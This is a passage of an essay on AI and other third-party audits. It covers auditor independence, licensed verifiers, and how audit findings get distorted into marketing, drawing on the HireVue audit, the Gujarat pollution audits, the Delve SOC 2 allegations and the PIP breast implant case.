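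Avani Desai (2026) welcomes the accord but points out in *Schellman CEO* that it doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could therefore help design a company's controls and then assess them. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from a rule that favoured accredited firms. The objection is still a good one, and Brundage and colleagues propose some of the missing rules. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms that make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. People moving between AI companies and audit firms would have to wait before taking certain roles.

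### Licensed verifiers and their certificates

Other US proposals would give outside bodies a more formal role. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview from the Center for Democracy and Technology, covers state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans. Fathom promotes licensed private verifiers, known as *independent verification organisations*.

Supporters see these organisations as an alternative to self-assessment by companies, which have an obvious reason to be lenient, and to assessment by governments, which may lack the expertise and speed. Brundage and colleagues make this case for private auditors, both commercial and nonprofit.

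A market is already forming without licences. Desai describes a joint product from AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' body. It pairs a SOC 2 report with a certificate called AIUC-1 and includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents. These would catch a lasting fault within about three months, far sooner than annual tests but later than the weekly calculation for the shop's chatbot. Desai also warns that expensive assessments could shut out small developers, who can't spread the cost over as many customers as Google can.

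The objection about who pays the verifiers applies here too, but CDT raises more basic difficulties. It's hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what they should, to predict how people will use a system, and to agree on which risks matter most. A licence can establish that a verifier is competent and free of conflicts, but it can't give the verifier a reliable measurement if none exists. METR, which has evaluated frontier models since 2023, couldn't determine in June 2026 whether one model's time horizon was closer to 11 hours or 270 hours. A licensed verifier with the same data would still have had to issue or refuse the certificate.

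The exact moment a certificate expires also matters if the certificate brings legal benefits. Suppose a law protects certified developers from some lawsuits. A validity condition fails on 1 May, the model causes an accident on 10 May, and the developer learns of the failed condition on 12 May. If the protection lasts until the developer finds out, developers will have a reason not to check whether their conditions still hold. If it ends on 1 May, every developer will have a reason to monitor its conditions, but a careful one may be liable for a change it couldn't have seen, perhaps in a model hosted by somebody else. The second rule is harsher on developers but probably better, because the person hurt on 10 May had even less chance of noticing the change. The law could also require verifiers to publish their findings with each certificate, so that a court could see whether anyone had tested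 for the fault that caused the accident.

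## How audit reports come to be used as safety certificates

Buyers can treat an ordinary audit report as a certificate even if the auditor gave no verdict. This usually happens as people quote the report and shorten it. Suppose the provider of the shop's chatbot uses the finding of 3 March in its marketing:

An audit finding can lose its date and details as a company repeats it. Suppose a company's press release in April 2026 says that in March, an independent auditor using version 2.1 of the test set found that its chatbot gets 98.8% of its answers right. The company's October brochure leaves out the date of the audit and says "98.8% correct in an independent audit against version 2.1 of the test set." In 2027, its badge also leaves out the score and the test set, and says only "Independently audited AI."

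The press release's writer left out the scope, which was 1,000 English text prompts sent to a trial shop. The brochure's author then removed the date, because by October it made the result look old. The badge's designer removed the score and the standard, which few customers would recognise. Each may have seen only the previous version. Scope is likely to be cut first because it takes the most words and gives customers reasons to hesitate.

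### HireVue's audit

HireVue sells software that scores job applicants on recorded video interviews and games. In April and May 2020, ORCAA, a consultancy led by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, audited one use of the software, a set of ready-made assessments for early-career applicants. In this use, the software ranked the candidates, and the employer interviewed those at the top, rejected those at the bottom and had a person review the rest.

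ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit*, dated 15 December 2020, sets out several limits of its HireVue audit. The audit didn't cover the custom assessments that HireVue builds for particular employers. ORCAA had encouraged the company to pick a challenging case, so the case it examined was "not necessarily common or representative" of the business. ORCAA checked whether the software's scores matched those that trained reviewers or psychometric tests would give, which doesn't show that high scorers do the job well. It also relied on HireVue's own account of which improvements the company had made.

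The first of the "main findings" in ORCAA's report on HireVue is a verdict: "The assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". ORCAA adds that it found no operational risks for employers who use them, and that every assessment complies with the main US standard on hiring discrimination for race, ethnicity, gender and age. The report explains how HireVue calculates impact ratios, with an invented example, but gives no ratio for any real assessment. An employer who wanted a minimum ratio of 0.9 instead of 0.8 couldn't have used the report to check whether an assessment met it. "As advertised" is also an odd standard, because HireVue writes the advertising and can then quote the audit in it.

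One of the more useful results attracted less attention. HireVue's software sets aside about 5% of videos for a person to score, for example because the answer is very short or inaudible. Analysis prompted by the audit showed that this happened at different rates for different ethnic groups, mainly because minority candidates gave more very short answers. HireVue then let the software score those answers too, which closed the gap. But a candidate who says "I don't know" might have preferred a human reviewer, and the report doesn't give the scores such answers now receive.

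HireVue (2021) announced the results on 12 January, four weeks after the date of the report. The press release quoted the verdict as "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". ORCAA had written "The assessments" in a report about one kind of assessment, so replacing "The" with the company's name made the claim sound broader. In the next sentence, HireVue explained that ORCAA had examined an assessment for early-career hiring, but called this "a representative use case", which is nearly the opposite of what ORCAA had written. The release didn't mention when ORCAA had done the work or that it hadn't checked the improvements. HireVue's blog post of the same day included the company's name in the quotation without brackets.

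The release also announced that HireVue had removed visual analysis from all new assessments. A year earlier, EPIC (2021), a privacy group, had complained to the Federal Trade Commission about the company's use of facial analysis. HireVue attributed the removal to its own research and said it was independent of the audit. According to ORCAA's report, older models still used visual features and would lose them only as their annual reviews came up. A reader who saw the two announcements together could easily have thought an auditor had approved a product with no facial analysis.

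When HireVue announced a further round of audits, which began in January 2023, it no longer gave details of the earlier ones. It referred to having previously commissioned "a number of independent audits of its technology", without identifying an assessment, a year or a standard.

### The complaint and the reply

Critics accused HireVue of using ORCAA's audit as a publicity stunt. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* reports that articles in Fast Company, VentureBeat and MIT Technology Review said the company had mischaracterised the audit. A critique reposted by Low (2021) argued that HireVue appeared to want favourable press more than honest self-examination. Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of a company that monitors AI for bias, told The Markup that ORCAA's analysis was thoughtful but that turning it into marketing undermined the whole field.

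HireVue replied that it had published the report and that the press release specified a particular scenario. Its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, said ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use, and that the one they chose overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates take. This is a fair answer to the charge of concealment, because anyone could compare the report with the release, and journalists did. It is a weaker defense of the word "representative", because two assessments can share many components while one has a much larger gap between groups, and ORCAA had specifically warned against generalizing.

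The Markup also reports that ORCAA didn't examine the algorithms' code or training data. Zuloaga said HireVue hadn't limited the auditors' access in any way. O'Neil was the person best placed to correct a misleading quotation publicly, but she said she couldn't comment on the audit. ORCAA gained some publicity too. ORCAA's *Fortune*, a page on its website, repeats a magazine's praise for HireVue as an example for other businesses.

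In *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu use the term *audit-washing* for audits that give false assurance that a company follows the law or accepted norms. As with greenwashing, the company takes credit for responsible behaviour without having to do much. They attribute the problem largely to inadequate audits and unclear standards. HireVue's audit differed in that it led the company to change something. Even when an auditor examines a narrow question thoughtfully, the company can still quote the report in its marketing.

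### Readings just below the limit

At HireVue, the problem arose after the audit was finished. A pass mark and a paying client can also distort an auditor's measurements, and the best evidence comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and send the readings to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

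Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. They divided 473 plants at random into two groups, one of which kept the old system. In the other, the researchers assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at a random selection of plants. In the second year, auditors with accurate readings also earned more.

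Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, which are fine airborne particles. According to Duflo and colleagues' summary, the true figure was 59%, so at least 52% of plants broke the limit while their auditors reported that they met it. 3ie (2019), which published an evaluation of the scheme, notes that the false readings tended to cluster just below the limit. An auditor who wants to keep a client has reason to report such a reading, because it satisfies the regulator and attracts less suspicion than a much lower one.

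Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a false reading that met the standard. The plants also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn about high readings. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. But the reform changed the assignment, payment and checking of auditors together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each change contributed. Paying auditors centrally, for example, might achieve little if nobody repeats their measurements.

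There is a similar temptation with the shop's chatbot, which passes the one-sided 95% rule with at most 12 failures. If the provider had paid the two people who cleared five of the grader's flags, and could choose whether to hire them again, they would have had a reason to be lenient about the fifth. A second auditor could quickly check whether they were by reading the five cleared answers, if the first auditor kept them.

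If auditors published failure counts instead of only "pass", readers could also look for a pattern across many audits. Suppose that 34 audits use the same rule, under which 12 failures is a pass and 13 is not, and that each reports one of those two numbers. Without pressure to pass, roughly half should report each number. If 30 report 12 and only four report 13, a split at least that lopsided towards passing would occur by chance about three times in a million. It wouldn't prove that auditors had cheated, because providers might have repaired their chatbots until they just passed, or kept the failing reports private. In Gujarat, repeated measurements ruled out such innocent explanations.

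### The allegations against Delve

Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, promised to use AI to help companies get security reports and certificates in days instead of months. Its customers included the AI companies Lovable, Bland and Wispr Flow. Many customers wanted a SOC 2 report, which large buyers often require before they sign a contract.

*Delve* (deepdelver, 2026), an anonymous article published in March 2026, accused the company Delve of faking compliance. The writer describes working for one of Delve's clients and draws on a leaked spreadsheet that linked to hundreds of reports. Of 494 SOC 2 reports, 493 contain the same sentence about security software on employees' devices. All 259 Type 2 reports allegedly describe the same tests with the same results. Each includes the explanation that the auditor couldn't test the response to security incidents "because there no security incidents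 reported", with the same word missing. Some draft reports contained the auditor's conclusions before the customer had described its own systems.

Delve denies this. According to Sherry's *The Delve Scandal*, the company replied on 20 March that compliance platforms commonly start from standard templates, so overlap is to be expected, and that customers choose independent, accredited auditors. In a video on 3 April, the founders said a malicious attacker had used fabricated claims and material taken out of context (*Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud*, The Tech, 2026). Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed it from its directory. In May, a Fortune article about another company still described the matter as allegations (Kubinec, *Greenboard raises $15.5 million to keep compliance from slowing down business*, 2026).

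The defence about templates is reasonable for descriptions of security measures, because many small software companies take the same precautions. It is weaker for results. All 259 Type 2 reports allegedly record that the company had no significant changes of staff or responsibilities during the audit. If each company had a 95% chance of a period without such changes, the chance of this at all 259 would be about two in a million. However, Delve's chief executive described the leaked files as drafts, and placeholder results in a draft do no harm if an auditor replaces them after testing the controls. To settle the question, someone would have to compare the drafts with the signed reports and see the auditors' records of their work.

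Sherry reports that two customers ran their own checks. Wispr Flow found gaps between its policies and its practice after starting an internal audit, and Bland hired an independent auditor to review everything. The gaps at Wispr Flow are further evidence for the accusation, but only weak evidence, because a company with an honest auditor could have them too.

According to the anonymous author, quite a few large companies never opened the report and just ticked a box. Stricter ones asked to see the risk assessment or the results of a simulated attack, and the author's employer lost sales because it couldn't supply them. Delve's software allegedly let a customer publish a page listing its security measures before doing any of the work. A buyer who relied only on that page would have seen neither test results nor an audit report.

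Auditors can also treat other auditors' work as evidence of safety. In its report on HireVue, ORCAA listed the company's SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and FedRAMP credentials and accepted the company's assurances about data security, because ORCAA had no expertise in the subject. ORCAA disclosed this, and nothing suggests that the credentials were unsound. But anyone who cited the report as evidence that candidates' videos were safe would have been relying on documents that ORCAA didn't claim to have checked.

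### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled many of its breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved design. Hundreds of thousands of women received the implants before French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, and PIP's founder later went to prison.

The implants had carried the CE mark. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had assessed PIP's quality system and design documents. It inspected the factory several times but announced its visits, and staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors came. Surgeons and patients could take the mark as evidence about the implant, but TÜV had approved procedures and a design that the company wasn't following.

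Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV and argued that if its inspectors had examined PIP's purchase records, they would have noticed how little approved gel PIP was buying. In February 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But a notified body with evidence that a device might not meet the requirements had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its duties. The court left the conditions for claiming damages to national law.

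Schmitt lost in Germany later that year. But in 2020, Germany's highest civil court accepted that patients could in principle sue a notified body that had neglected its duties. In 2021, an appeal court in Paris found that TÜV had been negligent. European medical device rules now require surprise inspections at least once every five years.

An auditor of a hosted model depends on the provider in much the same way. If the provider knows when the test will happen, it can send the auditor's prompts to a better configuration. Surprise tests through an ordinary customer's account would make this harder. The duty to follow up warning signs also applies well to AI audits. If an auditor noticed that the trial shop's answers were slower and more careful than the real shop's, they should investigate before signing anything.

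### Publishing reports and controlling quotations

Publishing the full report helped people expose HireVue's use of the word "representative", but didn't stop the company from using the word. Publication would have been more useful if ORCAA had included the impact ratios. Publishing reports might have helped most in Delve's case, because the alleged copying only became obvious when someone could compare hundreds of documents. A customer normally sees only its own SOC 2 report and perhaps a few from suppliers, because there are restrictions on who may use such reports.

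Security reports contain network diagrams and signatures that nobody should post online. Auditors could leave these out and publish the tests and results, or deposit the full reports with a professional body that searches for identical results. If publication were compulsory, fewer companies might volunteer for audits. O'Neil told The Markup that potential clients most often turn ORCAA down because an audit might find a problem they can't fix, and they could then no longer plausibly deny knowing about it. A law that requires audits avoids this difficulty, as long as companies can't decide for themselves whether it applies to them.

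A contract can also control how the audited company quotes the report. ORCAA could have required HireVue to include the type of assessment and the date of the work wherever it quoted the verdict, and reserved the right to publish a correction. An auditor can make compliance easy by writing a summary in advance that is short enough for a brochure. For the chatbot, it might read "12 failures in 1,000 English text prompts, test set 2.1, 3 March 2026." The contract should restrict only the audited company and leave everyone else free to quote and criticise the report, unlike MLCommons' ban on unofficial benchmark results.

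Such a clause works only if the auditor is willing to enforce it against a client. A certification body that owns a registered mark has more power than a small consultancy because it can withdraw permission to use the mark, but a company that loses the mark can still write "independently audited".

Expiry dates would have helped when HireVue later referred to unnamed audits, because a buyer could have asked whether any of them was still current. They don't help when a report was false on the day the auditor signed it. TÜV had to renew its approval of PIP periodically, and each renewal gave the public another reason to trust implants that didn't match the documents.

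### Payment, liability and advertising law

Gujarat provides good evidence for paying auditors independently and checking their work. The same approach might suit SOC 2 reports. The anonymous article alleges that more than 99% of Delve's recent clients used one of two audit firms. If that's true, those firms had a strong reason not to upset Delve. If auditors were assigned at random, their next job wouldn't depend on a platform's goodwill.

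Assigning auditors at random would be harder for frontier models, because few organisations can do the work and some need months to learn a developer's systems. The engineers in Gujarat also measured particulates with established methods, so a second measurement could expose a false one. A second AI audit might not, because honest auditors can disagree by more than a dishonest one would need to change a result. Independent payment wouldn't have affected HireVue's press release either, since the company could have misquoted an auditor whoever paid.

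Liability gives certifiers a reason to look more closely, but it can take a long time to establish. In the PIP litigation, more than a decade passed between the discovery of the fraud and the Paris ruling. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on the reports may also face legal consequences if the reports are flawed. A shop that relied on a chatbot audit could be in the same position, so it should ask before buying whether the auditor accepts responsibility to anyone other than the client.

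Auditors who report only findings would probably be sued less often, because they promise less. That would encourage small firms to enter the market, but an injured customer might then be able to sue only the shop and the provider. A sensible rule would make auditors liable for false or careless findings as well as for verdicts. For example, an auditor who sees 20 failures and reports 12 has misled readers, even if the report never calls the chatbot safe.

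Advertising law can apply to a company that quotes an audit. US law prohibits claims that give a misleading overall impression, even if each statement is literally true. The order against accessiBe concerned promises about what its product could do, but a regulator could apply the same principle to a badge that presents a narrow audit as a general endorsement. HireVue would have been a difficult target because it mentioned early-career hiring in the same paragraph and offered readers the full report. The case would be clear against a company that used a dated test of one version to advertise a different product. But regulators usually act after customers have relied on the claim, so this remedy deters misuse more than it prevents it.

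### What separate findings would have prevented

Separating findings from verdicts would have made the most difference at HireVue. If ORCAA had not written that the assessments worked "as advertised", the company would have had to quote an impact ratio or write its own praise and take responsibility for it. Readers would also have learned how large the gaps between groups were. HireVue could still have announced that it had undergone an independent audit, and many employers would not have read beyond the announcement.

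In Gujarat, the auditors reported readings, and the regulator decided what to do about a plant that exceeded the limit. Separating these roles didn't keep the auditors honest, because they knew the limit and the plants paid them. A chatbot auditor who publishes only a count is under the same pressure if everyone knows that the buyer will accept 12 failures and reject 13.

SOC 2 Type 2 reports already list the tests and their results alongside the opinion. If the allegations against Delve are true, somebody invented the results too, and leaving out the opinion would still have produced 259 copies of the same false findings. Neither a report with an opinion nor one with only findings protects a reader from invented evidence, so the reader needs someone who can check the system or the original records.

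If the notified body had stated plainly that it had reviewed PIP's documents but had not tested the gel in implants on sale, surgeons would have known what had not been checked. That statement wouldn't have revealed the industrial silicone, but an unannounced factory visit or a laboratory test of a few implants bought from a hospital might have.
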